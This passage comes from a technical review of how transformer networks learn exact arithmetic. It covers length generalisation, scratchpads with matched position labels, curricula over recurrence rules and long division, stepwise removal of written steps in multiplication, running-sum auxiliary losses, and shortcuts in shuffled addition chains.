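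The related task needs to share some of the computation. When the longer task was to copy the first of the two numbers, addition did not improve, so familiarity with long inputs is not enough. Cai and colleagues also measured how much each task depended on each attention head by replacing the head's output with its average. As training progressed, addition worked better at the longer lengths when the two tasks relied on the same heads. This correlation doesn't show that sharing heads caused the improvement.

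The effect was unstable. Some of the five random seeds showed little transfer, and accuracy between 17 and 32 digits rose and fell sharply during training. Transfer was strongest when neither task was more than twice as long as the other. With a larger gap, the network may have learned to treat the tasks differently according to length.

Pretraining on ordinary text and code can help in a similar way. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model, from checkpoints saved between 160,000 and 2.56 million steps into pretraining. Later checkpoints handled longer sums and larger mazes after fine-tuning, even though none of these experiments involved longer related tasks.

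### Written steps and matched positions

Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, trained networks on a single mixture of sums, without ordered stages. Each sum had 2 to 10 numbers of 1 to 10 digits. After training, the networks could add as many as 30 numbers of up to 30 digits each.

The first of the method's two parts is a scratchpad containing the running total after each number, with the digits reversed. For 57 + 48 + 96, the network writes 000, 750, 501 and 102, which stand for 0, 57, 105 and 201. Each new total requires adding only two numbers.

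The second part is a set of matched position labels. Every digit has one label for its place value, so all units digits share a label, and another for its number's place in the list. This second label matches each number to the running total it is added to, so 96 shares a label with 501, the reversed total of the first two numbers. During training, the labels start from a random value, like the randomly shifted positions in the parity experiments.

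| Positions | Final answer only | Running totals written out |
|---|---|---|
| No encoding, or FIRE (a learned encoding of distance) | Training range only | Slightly further, at most about 13 numbers of 12 digits |
| Matched labels | Training range only | At least 67.8% correct at every size up to 30 numbers of 30 digits |

The accuracy in the last cell is the median over several runs of a six-layer network. A smaller network with two layers and two attention heads per layer did better, with at least 90% accuracy at every size.

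Matched positions alone gave almost no improvement outside the training range, and the scratchpad alone allowed sums with only a few more digits and a few more numbers. Nearly all of the gain appeared only when Cho and colleagues combined the two, so it can't be split between them. The attention patterns make the reason fairly clear. With both, each head attended to a small, fixed number of tokens at each step. When adding eleven numbers, a network with neither attended to all of them at once. The scratchpad reduces how many tokens each step depends on, and the matched positions mark which tokens those are.

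The comparison is less complete for parity because Cho and colleagues didn't test matched positions without a scratchpad. With a scratchpad alone, the better networks worked on strings of up to about 35 bits, and with a scratchpad and matched positions they were nearly perfect at 100 bits. For multiplication, the networks trained on pairs of numbers with up to 10 digits. The scratchpad alone gave some correct answers at 12 by 12 digits, while the combination scored at least 78.55% on problems of up to 20 by 15 digits.

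This is strong evidence of generalisation beyond the hardest training problems, but the designer supplied much of the procedure. The labels mark which digits belong in the same column, which the network would otherwise have to learn. Cho and colleagues also padded all numbers with zeros to the length of the longest possible answer, and results were moderately worse without this padding. They acknowledge that the method works only for tasks whose structure the designer knows in advance.

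### Adding recurrence rules one at a time

A curriculum can also add new rules instead of longer inputs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained networks to continue sequences in which each number depends on the previous two:

q_t = a₁q_(t−1) + a₂q_(t−2) (mod 127).

A sequence that starts with 1, 2 continues with 3, 5, 8, 13 when a₁ = a₂ = 1, and with 7, 20, 61, 55 when a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3. In the harder version of the task, the network has to infer from the numbers which of several rules produced a sequence.

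A two-layer network trained on all the rules together learned two of them, and wider or deeper networks learned three. With four rules, even 12-layer networks fitted the training sequences but scored close to chance on new ones, which suggests they had memorised the data. Elsewhere, the paper gives the limit of joint training as four rules. Chen and colleagues then started with two rules and added another whenever test accuracy reached 95%, keeping the earlier rules in the training data. With this curriculum, a two-layer network learned five rules and a four-layer network learned ten.

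They found a similar benefit when they hid 10% of the numbers in each sequence. A four-layer network trained on two rules together failed to learn them within 1,200 passes through the data. It reached over 98% accuracy when it learned the rules one after the other, or when it learned both on complete sequences before any numbers were hidden. In the second case, accuracy dropped when numbers were first hidden but recovered within 40 passes.

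So networks trained with the curriculum found solutions that joint training missed, at least for these networks and training budgets. A six-layer network did learn the two rules with gaps through joint training, so in that case the curriculum made up for a lack of depth. Four-layer networks went through the curriculum faster than two-layer ones, but the results give little evidence on whether the curriculum is faster than joint training. The tests used new sequences that followed the same rules, so they don't show whether the networks could handle anything harder than the last stage.

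Chen and colleagues checked whether some of their networks computed each number from the most recent ones. They took networks trained on two rules and gave them six random numbers, followed by two numbers that obeyed one of the rules. The networks produced the correct next number at least 98% of the time, so they didn't need the sequence to be valid from the start.

Training with gaps could weaken this behaviour. In an easier version of the task, a label before each number named the rule to use. All four networks trained on complete sequences applied the named rule to the last two numbers every time, even when the sequence was random. Two of the four networks trained with gaps did so only 29% and 59% of the time for one of the rules, even though the test sequences had no gaps. Chen and colleagues report these tests only for two rules, so it is unclear how the ten-rule network computes its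 answers.

The experiments also include a case in which the order of difficulty within a sequence matters. If each number is the sum of the previous three, then subtracting the equation for q_(t−1) from the one for q_t gives

q_t = 2q_(t−1) − q_(t−4).

This formula uses two earlier numbers instead of three, but it can't predict the fourth number in the sequence because there is no number four places before it. Networks tended to learn such formulas when the formulas could be used from early in the sequence, and then failed on the first prediction. Giving the first prediction 40 times as much weight in the loss led the networks to learn the original rule at every position, but they learned the later positions more slowly.

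### Long division in stages

*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026) combined an ordered curriculum with a new written format. Both of its networks had six layers and first trained on ordinary text. One was dense, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through two of four MLPs in every layer.

The old division format required the network to guess large multiples of the divisor. The new one follows school long division. For 3024 ÷ 6, the network divides 30 by 6 to get 5 with remainder 0, brings down the 2 to get 0 with remainder 2, then brings down the 4 and divides 24 by 6 to get 4, which gives 504. The curriculum began with addition and subtraction, then added the multiplication table, multiplication of longer numbers and finally division.

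| Division format | Training | Dense network | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing multiples | Mixed, 100,000 steps | 8% | 8% |
| Guessing multiples | Staged, 100,000 steps | 4% | 20% |
| Digit by digit | Staged, 30,000 steps | 56% | 60% |
| Digit by digit | Mixed | not tested | not tested |

The paper's headline improvement from 4% to 60% compares the dense network in one format with the mixture of experts in the other. Changing only the format raises the dense network's score from 4% to 56% and the mixture of experts' score from 20% to 60%. These scores come from only 25 problems and a single random seed, so 4% is one correct answer, but the difference between the formats is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions.

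The improvement probably came mostly from the written format. Staging with the old format gave poor results, even with more than three times as many training steps. Multiplication also had its own stage in the new curriculum, but its format required the network to add as many as nine numbers in one step, and the network scored 0% on multiplication in the same small test. Neither comparison shows that staging was unnecessary. The two staged curricula differed in more than the division format, and Kasliwal never trained a network on the new format without stages, which the paper lists as a limitation.

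In a larger test of 1,000 divisions, the dense network scored 32.6% overall. It scored 86.7% on the 300 problems with a divisor from 2 to 9, but 9.4% on the 700 with a two-digit divisor. The format of the written steps probably explains much of this gap. Dividing 157 by 37 requires finding the largest multiple of 37 that fits into 157, and the steps give the correct multiple without showing how to find it.

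The staged order also made the skill easy to lose. When training continued from 30,000 to 50,000 steps, the data file ran out and restarted with addition and subtraction. The dense network's accuracy on single-digit divisors fell from 86.7% to zero, while its accuracy on sums of up to three digits rose to 99%. Chen and colleagues' networks also got worse at an old rule when a new one was introduced, but they recovered because the old rule stayed in the training data.

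The division test had no separate set of longer problems. For addition, the dense network got none of 486 four-digit sums right at either checkpoint. Tokenization may be part of the cause. Many two- and three-digit numbers are a single token, while four-digit numbers break into irregular pieces, so the longer sums were also unfamiliar for a reason unrelated to carrying.

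## Multiplication: removing written steps gradually, and supervising running sums

When Kasliwal's network got a multiplication wrong, it had usually computed the small products correctly but added them incorrectly. For 983 × 43, the network wrote all six products correctly, from 900 × 40 = 36,000 to 3 × 3 = 9, but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. A network that answers without writing any steps has to do all of this addition in its hidden states. Researchers have trained networks to do this by gradually removing the written steps, or by making the networks predict a running sum for each column.

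### Why the middle digits are hard

Number the digits of both factors from the units up, so that 1234 has a₀ = 4 and a₃ = 1, and 5678 has b₀ = 8 and b₃ = 5. The product of a_i and b_j belongs in column i + j of the answer. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the calculation for column k as

s_k = the sum of a_i · b_j over all pairs with i + j = k,

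ĉ_k = s_k + r_(k−1),

c_k = ĉ_k mod 10, r_k = ⌊ĉ_k / 10⌋,

where r_(k−1) is the carry from the column to the right and c_k is the answer digit. The running sum ĉ_k contains both the digit to write and the carry to pass on. For 1234 × 5678 = 7,006,652, the columns are:

| k | Products | s_k | Carry in | ĉ_k | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4×8 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 4×7 + 3×8 | 52 | 3 | 55 | 5 | 5 |
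| 2 | 4×6 + 3×7 + 2×8 | 61 | 5 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4×5 + 3×6 + 2×7 + 1×8 | 60 | 6 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 2×6 + 1×7 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 2×5 + 1×6 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 1×5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

When two numbers are added, the carry is never more than 1. Here it reaches 6, and for 9999 × 9999 it reaches 35.

The units digit depends on only one of the 16 digit products. The leading digit depends on all of them, but a rough estimate usually gets close. If the numbers start with 12 and 56, their product lies between 6.72 and 7.41 million, so it starts with a 6 or a 7. A rough estimate doesn't work for the thousands digit, which changes from 6 to 2 when 1234 becomes 1235, and from 6 to 4 when 1234 becomes 2234.

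Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, measured this difference as the share of the uncertainty about an output digit Y that disappears when we learn some input digits X:

RelativeIG(Y, X) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H is entropy. The last digits of the two factors remove all uncertainty about the last digit of the product, and the first digits remove much of the uncertainty about the first. The language models they tested had picked up these patterns and often got the outer digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong.

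*Faith and Fate* was also an early test of training on written multiplication steps. Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph, with a node for every intermediate value and arrows to the values computed from it. The length of the longest path is the number of steps that must be done one after another. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on small multiplications, with and without the steps. Both versions were almost perfect on the sizes in the training data and failed on larger ones. Training long after accuracy levelled off cost another $90,000 and did not help.

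GPT-3 was more likely to be right when the partial calculations in a problem had also occurred in the training data. In four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from training, 82.3% of its correct answers followed at least one wrong step. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the model was matching pieces of familiar calculations. They also argued that errors must accumulate, because if each of n steps fails independently with probability ε, all of them succeed with probability (1 − ε)^n. But this argument doesn't limit how small ε can be, and later systems have made it very small.

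### From written steps to hidden ones

Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, tried to move the written steps into the hidden states directly. A teacher network first learns to write out the steps. A student network then learns to answer from the question and a selection of the teacher's hidden states, one per layer. The selection runs diagonally, from the lowest layer at the start of the steps to the highest layer near the end. Because the teacher is not available at test time, a third network, the emulator, learns to predict these states from the question alone. It minimises

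Σ_ℓ ‖z_ℓ − ẑ_ℓ‖²,

where z_ℓ is the teacher's state at layer ℓ and ẑ_ℓ is the prediction. Finally, the emulator and the student train together on answers only, and they may drift away from the teacher's method.

The choice of states greatly affected accuracy. With the diagonal, the 12-layer GPT-2 Small got every validation problem with two four-digit numbers right. When all the states came from the position just before the first step, it scored 29.9%, about the same as a network trained only on answers. The teacher has not yet written anything at that position, so its states could hardly contain more information than the question. Depth also seemed to matter. On five-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small reached 10%, while the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium reached 96%.

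A simpler method soon did better. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, used a single network and a curriculum they call stepwise internalisation. The network first learns to write out long multiplication in full. For 1234 × 5678 the steps are

9,872 + 86,380 (96,252) + 740,400 (836,652) + 6,170,000,

with the running totals in brackets and every number written units first. The network never has to add more than two numbers at once, which Kasliwal's format required. Training then removes the steps token by token, starting from the left. If x is the question, z₁ to z_m are the tokens of the steps and y is the answer, the loss at training step t is

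L(t) = −log P(z_(r+1), …, z_m, y | x), with r = min(m, ⌊Δ · t / T⌋ + o).

T is the number of training steps in an epoch (one pass through the data), Δ is the number of tokens removed per epoch, and o is a small random offset. At first r is close to zero, so the network trains on nearly all the written steps. Once r reaches m, only the answer is left. With Δ = 8, the 46 tokens for four-digit numbers are removed in about six epochs, and the 246 tokens for nine-digit numbers in about 31.

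Each removal suddenly changes what the network has to predict, and Deng and colleagues needed several precautions to keep training stable. They tested these on seven-digit numbers by leaving out one at a time:

- The random offset is zero 98% of the time. In the other 2% it removes extra tokens, which gives the network some practice at the next stage. Without it, accuracy fell to zero after about 50 tokens had gone and never recovered properly.
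- The optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, scales its updates using a running record of past gradients. This record is misleading after the loss changes, so they reset it at every removal. Without the reset, accuracy also collapsed for good.
- Removing tokens from the right instead of the left worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that the network can spread early steps over all the positions of the question, whereas late steps depend on the earlier ones and have only a few positions left before the answer.
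- Removing 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8 was too fast, and training failed to converge.

Even the full method was fragile. Its accuracy also dropped to zero at one point before recovering, and of two runs on nine-digit numbers that differed only in the random seed, one solved the task and the other failed. The successful runs were very accurate, though. The table shows the share of exact answers from GPT-2 Small:

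| Training | 4×4 digits | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Distillation from a teacher | 97% | 10% | not tested | not tested |
| Steps gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Steps written out at test time | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On nine-digit numbers, the network that had internalised the steps was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote them out. It can't have memorised the answers, since the 808,000 training problems are a negligible share of all pairs of nine-digit numbers.

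These results don't measure length generalisation, because Deng and colleagues trained and tested on numbers of the same length, with separate data for each size. The network that multiplied nine-digit numbers, for example, had trained on nine-digit numbers. With 11 digits, GPT-2 Small could no longer multiply without writing any steps, but a version that wrote some of them was more than 70% accurate and four times as fast as one that wrote them all.

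The method also worked on language problems, but it lost more accuracy there. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the language model Mistral 7B reached 51% without written steps when trained this way, compared with 68% when it wrote the steps and 38% when it was trained only on answers.

### What the network stores

The network could be accurate without still carrying out anything like long multiplication, so Bai and colleagues looked for the smallest network on which the method works and examined its parts. It had two layers with four attention heads each, and they trained it from scratch on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers. When they removed the written steps gradually during training, it got all 1,000 test problems right. The same network and a 12-layer version each got about 1% right when trained on answers alone.

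In the successful network, each first-layer head usually attends to just two digits at a given position, one from each factor. This lets the network form their product and store it in the hidden state at that position, where a second-layer head can read it later. In 1234 × 5678, for example, the hundreds digit requires 2×8, 3×7 and 4×6 from its own column. The first layer pairs 2 with 8 at the position of the 8, and pairs 3 with 7 and 4 with 6 at the position of the 6. For the carry, it pairs 3 with 8 and 4 with 7 at the position of the first answer digit. Second-layer heads read these positions when the network is about to write the hundreds digit. It is less clear where the network gets the remaining product, 4×8.

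Bai and colleagues then trained a linear probe to read ĉ_k from the second layer, after attention but before the MLP. The probe's error was much lower for the successful network than for the one trained only on answers. They also replaced single digits of the question and measured how the scores for each answer digit changed. Every digit that should matter had an effect in the successful network, but in the answer-only network some early digits had no effect on the middle of the answer.

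The written steps listed rows, such as 1234 × 8 = 9,872, and never included ĉ_k, which is the total of a column. The network therefore did more than learn to carry out the written steps within its layers.

The network can't be carrying from column to column in its hidden states either. The running sum appears in the second layer, which is the last, and the next position can read only the first layer's output. Only the digit from that result reaches later positions, because the network writes it down. For each column, the network must work out the carry again from the stored products and the digits already written. By the definition used here, this is a computational shortcut, though it is accurate at the length the network was trained on.

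### Predicting the running sum

Bai and colleagues also tracked how the network trained only on answers failed. It learned the units, tens and leading digits almost immediately, and the hundreds digit some time later. The other four digits never improved, even though by then they were the only ones still producing a training signal.

To help with these digits, they added an auxiliary loss to ordinary training on answers, with no written steps at any stage:

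L = L_answer + λ · L_sum,

L_sum = the average over heads h and columns k of (w_h · u_(h,k) − ĉ_k)².

Here u_(h,k) is the output of second-layer head h at the position where the network predicts digit k, and w_h is a vector learned along with the rest of the network. Two heads received this extra signal. For 1234 × 5678, their targets are 32, 55, 66, 66, 40, 20, 7 and 0, where the 0 is for the empty eighth column. With this change, the two-layer network reached 99%.

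Bai and colleagues conclude that ordinary training gets stuck because it fails to find the long-range connections between the input digits and the middle of the answer. The form of the new target, a running sum, probably helps too, because the squared error falls as the network adds each missing product. In the thousands column, a network that leaves out 2×7 and 1×8 gets 44 instead of 66. Adding 2×7 brings it to 58, which reduces the squared error. But the loss on the answer doesn't reflect this improvement, because the final digits of 44 and 58 are both wrong. Partial progress goes unrewarded in much the same way in hidden parity.

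Designing this loss requires knowing that the answer can be computed in columns, and that one number per column captures all the information needed to compute the next one. Bai and colleagues accept that the loss is specific to the task and hope that others will find more general versions. Written steps also require someone who knows the procedure, but written solutions exist for many more kinds of problems than formulas for useful hidden quantities do.

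The experiment is more convincing as a diagnosis than as a training method. It shows that two layers are enough and that training can find suitable weights. The loss supplies the value of each running sum but not which digits to combine, so the network had to learn the pairs. Its attention formed a tree similar to that of the network trained by gradually removing steps, plus one head that attended to all the relevant digits at once. Bai and colleagues report no controls with other targets, such as s_k without the carry or the scrambled states that Gokul and Meher tried, so it is hard to tell which part of the target matters. They also tested only four-digit numbers.

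Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that multiplication has long-range dependencies only because researchers write the numbers in a line and ask for the answer in one pass. If the products of all pairs of binary digits are arranged in a grid, a simple local rule is enough to compute the answer. Each value moves diagonally towards the first column, where every cell keeps its remainder after division by two and passes the carry to its neighbour. A small convolutional network with 321 parameters learned this rule from single steps of multiplications with 2 to 6 bits. Applied repeatedly, with rounding after each step, it made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits.

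The layout completes part of the multiplication in advance, since the grid already contains every partial product in a position that reflects its column. The local training signal also did not help transformers in the same way. They learned the single step perfectly from the same data, but failed completely on longer numbers when they had to repeat it. Wei explains that attention spreads its weight over all the cells, so patterns learned on a small grid turn into noise on a large one.

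### Why the baselines differ

Accuracy on four-digit multiplication without written steps varies widely between papers, even when the networks train only on answers. Some of the variation comes from how the digits are formatted. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer networks from scratch on a million problems, chosen so that examples with many carries were common. Putting a space token between the digits raised the share of exact answers from 1% to 89%.

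| Network | Training problems | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2 or 12 layers, from scratch | 80,800 | about 1% |
| Deng and colleagues, GPT-2 Small, pretrained | 808,000 | 29% |
| GPT-2 Medium, pretrained | 808,000 | 76% |
| GPT-2 Large, pretrained | 808,000 | 34% |
| Satariyan and colleagues, digits only | 1 million | 1% |
| The same network with spaces | 1 million | 89%, 80% and 78% with three seeds |

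Bai and colleagues' 12-layer network was as deep as GPT-2 Small, so depth alone doesn't explain why it scored 1% and GPT-2 Small scored 29%. GPT-2 was pretrained on ordinary text and then trained on ten times as many multiplications, and either could be the reason. Size doesn't explain the scores either, because GPT-2 Large did much worse than Medium. Deng and colleagues also cite MathGLM, a family of models built for arithmetic. Its two-billion-parameter version scored 95% after training on some 50 million examples with a curriculum.

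The space tokens may help because a transformer predicts each token from the position before it. Without spaces, the hidden state at one digit has to both represent that digit and compute the next. A space has no value to represent, so the hidden state at its position can be used to compute the next digit. But spaces also give the network more positions to compute in and may make the columns easier to align. Satariyan and colleagues did not separate these explanations. They trained the version without spaces only once, though for twice as long, and its middle digits never improved.

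With spaces, the network learned the digits from the outside in, and it did learn to handle carries. Satariyan and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They took two problems with the same column sum but different carries, 5 and 10, and copied the hidden state before the thousands digit from the first problem to the second. When they copied the state after the fifth of the six layers, the digit changed to match the new carry in 84% of cases. Since the column sums were equal, the copied state could hold either the carry or the whole running sum ĉ_k. Most of the remaining errors were off by one, as expected if the carry were slightly wrong.

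Other changes to the training have worked even on five-digit numbers. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a tiny transformer to over 99.9% accuracy with no written steps. They began with multiplication by a single digit, where attention covered only three neighbouring digits at a time and long runs of carries caused errors. With three attention heads, writing the answer from the units digit upwards raised accuracy on this task from 89.8% to 99.3%. Wei attributes the five-digit result to a careful combination of such changes, including extra depth and a different mix of training problems.

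The finding that standard training fails on four-digit multiplication therefore applies to particular networks, formats and amounts of data. Gradually removing written steps and supervising running sums make the task much easier to learn, but with Satariyan and colleagues' spaces, a network can learn most of it without supervision of intermediate results.

### Exact arithmetic in late 2026

GPT-4 got 6% right when Qiu and colleagues asked it to multiply four-digit numbers. Frontier models no longer have this problem. Mohsenvand published a comparison in *Sketchpad* on 31 October 2026. It used 220 problems, 20 at each length, made up of sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. The large models could reason at length before answering.

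| System | Products of 20-digit numbers | Sums of 1,000-digit numbers | All 220 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 20/20 | 20/20 | 220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20/20 | 19/20 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20/20 | 17/20 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20/20 | 9/20 | 207 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20/20 | 2/20 | 199 |
| Mistral-Large-4 | 7/20 | 0/20 | 168 |

The first three commercial models made errors only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. They got all 120 products right, which is strong evidence of reliability but still consistent with an error rate of up to about 2.5%.

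Small models that answer directly remain much weaker. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) limited five of them to ten tokens per answer. The two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 got 26.5% of products of three-digit numbers right. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, and when the tens digit was wrong, that digit still had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Models from other families did not show this pattern. Bai and colleagues found that their successful network represents even and odd digits as two separate groups, which suggests how a model could keep a digit's parity while losing its exact value.

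Sketchpad is a small network of 0.8 billion parameters, also from the Qwen3.5 family, that does arithmetic one local step at a time. Its input at each step is only three cells of a worksheet and the name of an operation. To multiply 1234 by 8, it first receives 4, 8 and an empty carry, and outputs the digit 2, the carry 3 and the next operation. Later it receives 3, 8 and the carry 3. Since 3 × 8 + 3 = 27, it outputs the digit 7 and the carry 2. An ordinary program writes these results on the worksheet and gives the network the next three cells.

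There are only 2,446 such views for all the procedures, which include addition, long multiplication, division and square roots. Mohsenvand trained the network on the correct output for every one, which is the most complete intermediate supervision of any method in this section. The original model got only 12 right. After training, it got them all right, and the correct token always scored at least 3.02 higher than any other, so small numerical differences between computers can't change the result.

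Because nothing else passes from one step to the next, a network that is correct on every view is correct on numbers of any length. Mohsenvand proved this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proof also shows that testing alone can't guarantee this for an ordinary chain of thought, where the network can read its earlier steps, because for any finite set of tests one can construct such a network that passes them all and fails on a longer problem.

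The guarantee depends on the program around the network, which lays out the problem and moves the view. The Lean proof assumes that the program does both correctly. The network has learned the rules for single steps, but much of what makes them work at any length lies outside the network. Sketchpad's view is always the same size, whereas Wei's transformers failed when their grid grew. The rules also don't cover deciding what to calculate. A version trained to use the worksheet in conversation solved 49.1% of a fresh set of GSM8K word problems, compared with 54.9% for the original model.

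Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, left more for the network to learn. Their agent is a simple recurrent network instead of a transformer. It moves over a grid, reads one symbol at a time, and decides what to write and where to go next:

h_(t+1) = A(x_t) h_t, symbol = B(x_t) h_t, move = C(x_t) h_t,

where x_t is the symbol it reads, h_t is its hidden state, and A, B and C are learned matrices that depend on the symbol. The agent writes the symbol and makes the move with the highest score. During training it saw every symbol and every move of a hand-written program that performs long multiplication, but not the program's internal state. It had to learn for itself what to remember between steps.

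Papazov and colleagues trained it on 10,000 decimal multiplications with numbers of up to five digits. The best agent made no errors on numbers of up to 180 digits, at which point the tests ran out of memory. For binary numbers, 750 examples were enough to reach 600 digits. The designers still helped by setting the size of the hidden state to 108, the number of internal states in the program the agent imitated.

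These results have been tested but not proven. At each length, Papazov and colleagues checked ten random pairs and all 100 pairs of numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 777 × 444, which they had found to be the hardest cases. They note that no general procedure can decide whether two such agents always behave alike.

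## Chains of additions and subtractions in fixed and shuffled order

Lin and colleagues, whose chains of additions and subtractions illustrated activation patching earlier, trained one network on chains whose lines always came in the order of calculation, and another on the same kind of chains with the lines shuffled. The first network learned to compute step by step, while the second learned a shortcut and did worse even on chains in the normal order. More varied data hurt here, unlike in several earlier cases, where a network failed on patterns that were rare in its training data and adding more of them helped.

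### Lines in the order of calculation

A typical problem is a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, followed by a request for c. Each equation after the first combines the previous result with one new number. Lin and colleagues used arithmetic modulo 23 to keep the numbers small and make each one a single token. They took this approach from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), in which a GPT-2 network that wrote out its steps did well on word problems longer than any in its training data. Lin and colleagues' network had to give the answer without writing out any steps.

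The model was a 12-layer GPT-2 with rotary position embeddings, trained from scratch on every possible one-step problem and on 25,000 templates for each length from two to five steps. Each template appeared with two sets of variable names, because models that saw only one set generalised poorly. Lin and colleagues removed test problems that began with the same two or more steps as a training problem, to prevent the model from recalling intermediate results.

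The network got 100% of new problems right at the training lengths, 99% with six steps and nearly 90% with seven. The researchers used patching to trace how it solved them. When they changed the first number, the effect appeared at the end of each line in turn, in deeper layers each time. When they changed the first two lines but kept the second line's result the same, the effect faded before the third line, so the network was passing on only the result.

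A second test limited how far back each token could attend. With a window of six tokens, the length of one line, the network could not solve five-step problems at all, but its accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous line. This network seems to have computed each result from the one before, whereas the networks that Li and colleagues examined merged shuffles in pairs.

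### Shuffled lines

Lin and colleagues trained the second network on up to five orderings of each problem, which made the training set about four times as large. The table shows the network's accuracy.

| Order of lines in the test | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | 100% | 87% | 57% | 43% | 23% |
| Reversed | 100% | 81% | 51% | 38% | 19% |
| Random | 100% | 83% | 53% | 37% | 23% |

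The first row is the most surprising, because the network trained only on ordered lines got all such problems right up to five steps.

The errors came mainly from lines that subtract a variable. In the example above, a is 8, b is 5 and c is 9. Without working out a or b, a network can get c by adding the printed numbers with their signs: 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. The order of the lines and the variable names don't affect this sum.

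If the second line is instead b = 3 − a, then b = 3 − 8 = −5, which is 18 modulo 23, and c = 4 + 18 = 22. Adding the printed numbers gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, and treating the line as a − 3 gives 9 again. The correct sum is 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1, or 22 modulo 23, because subtracting a variable flips the sign of every number that went into it. To get the signs right, the network has to determine which lines come later in the chain, and in shuffled text it can do this only by following the variable names.

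Lin and colleagues call this failure the "Variable as Subtrahend Plight". They measured it on 100 problems of each kind:

| Problem | No variable subtracted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps, in order | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| 3 steps, random order | 100% | 73% | 26% | – | – |
| 4 steps, in order | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 4 steps, random order | 100% | 23% | 8% | 8% | – |
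| 5 steps, in order | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| 5 steps, random order | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |

Guessing would score about 4%, so the network had learned essentially nothing about solving five-step problems with two or more subtracted variables. Each line after the first subtracts its variable 25% of the time, so about 32% of five-step problems have no subtracted variable. The network solved nearly all of those and a few of the others, which accounts for its overall accuracy of roughly 40%. At six steps, the share without a subtracted variable is 24%, close to the network's accuracy. By contrast, the accuracy of the network trained on ordered lines varied only slightly with the number of subtracted variables on seven-step problems.

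Patching supported this explanation. In a larger, pretrained version of the shuffled network, Lin and colleagues changed the first number in three-step problems. As long as no variable was subtracted, only the hidden states at the numbers and at the output affected the answer. When a variable was subtracted, the hidden state at that variable also affected the answer.

Lin and colleagues also tested four language models from 2024, which had to answer three-step problems without writing any steps. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variable to about 30% with two, whatever the order of the lines. It did better on nine-step chains without subtracted variables than on three-step chains with two. Rewriting the problems as stories about apples gave similar results. With the lines in order, GPT-4o fell from 94% to 28% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 98% to 35%. The shortcut would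 produce this pattern, but Lin and colleagues did not examine the models' internals.

### Why shuffling hurt

One explanation is that shuffling removed a regularity that made step-by-step computation easy. When the lines are in order, the variable in each line is always the previous result, so the network can ignore the variable's name and look back a few tokens. Lin and colleagues therefore think the successful network also relies on a pattern, and they conclude that transformers reason through shortcuts in both cases. By the definition used here, the network trained on ordered lines did compute step by step, but it did not have to learn which variable it was reading and would presumably fail if the lines were shuffled.

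The other explanation is that shuffled lines require the network to track variables, and that it lacked the depth and training data to do so. A 12-layer network can learn tracking alone. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained one on 450,000 short programs with lines such as k = 2, j = k and w = j, mixed with irrelevant assignments. It learned to follow chains of up to four assignments with over 99.9% accuracy, but for a long stretch of training it scored only 56%, mostly by answering with a number from one of the first two lines. Shuffled sums are harder, because these programs involved no arithmetic and defined every variable before using it.

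In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found that the data needed to train a model to reason without written steps grew exponentially with the number of linked facts, while the number of layers needed grew linearly. A curriculum reduced the data requirement but did not remove it. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a three-layer transformer stayed at 35–40% on four-step problems and generalised only when the elements of the chain came in certain orders. Order matters partly because most language models attend only to earlier tokens, which *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) links to their sensitivity to the order of premises.

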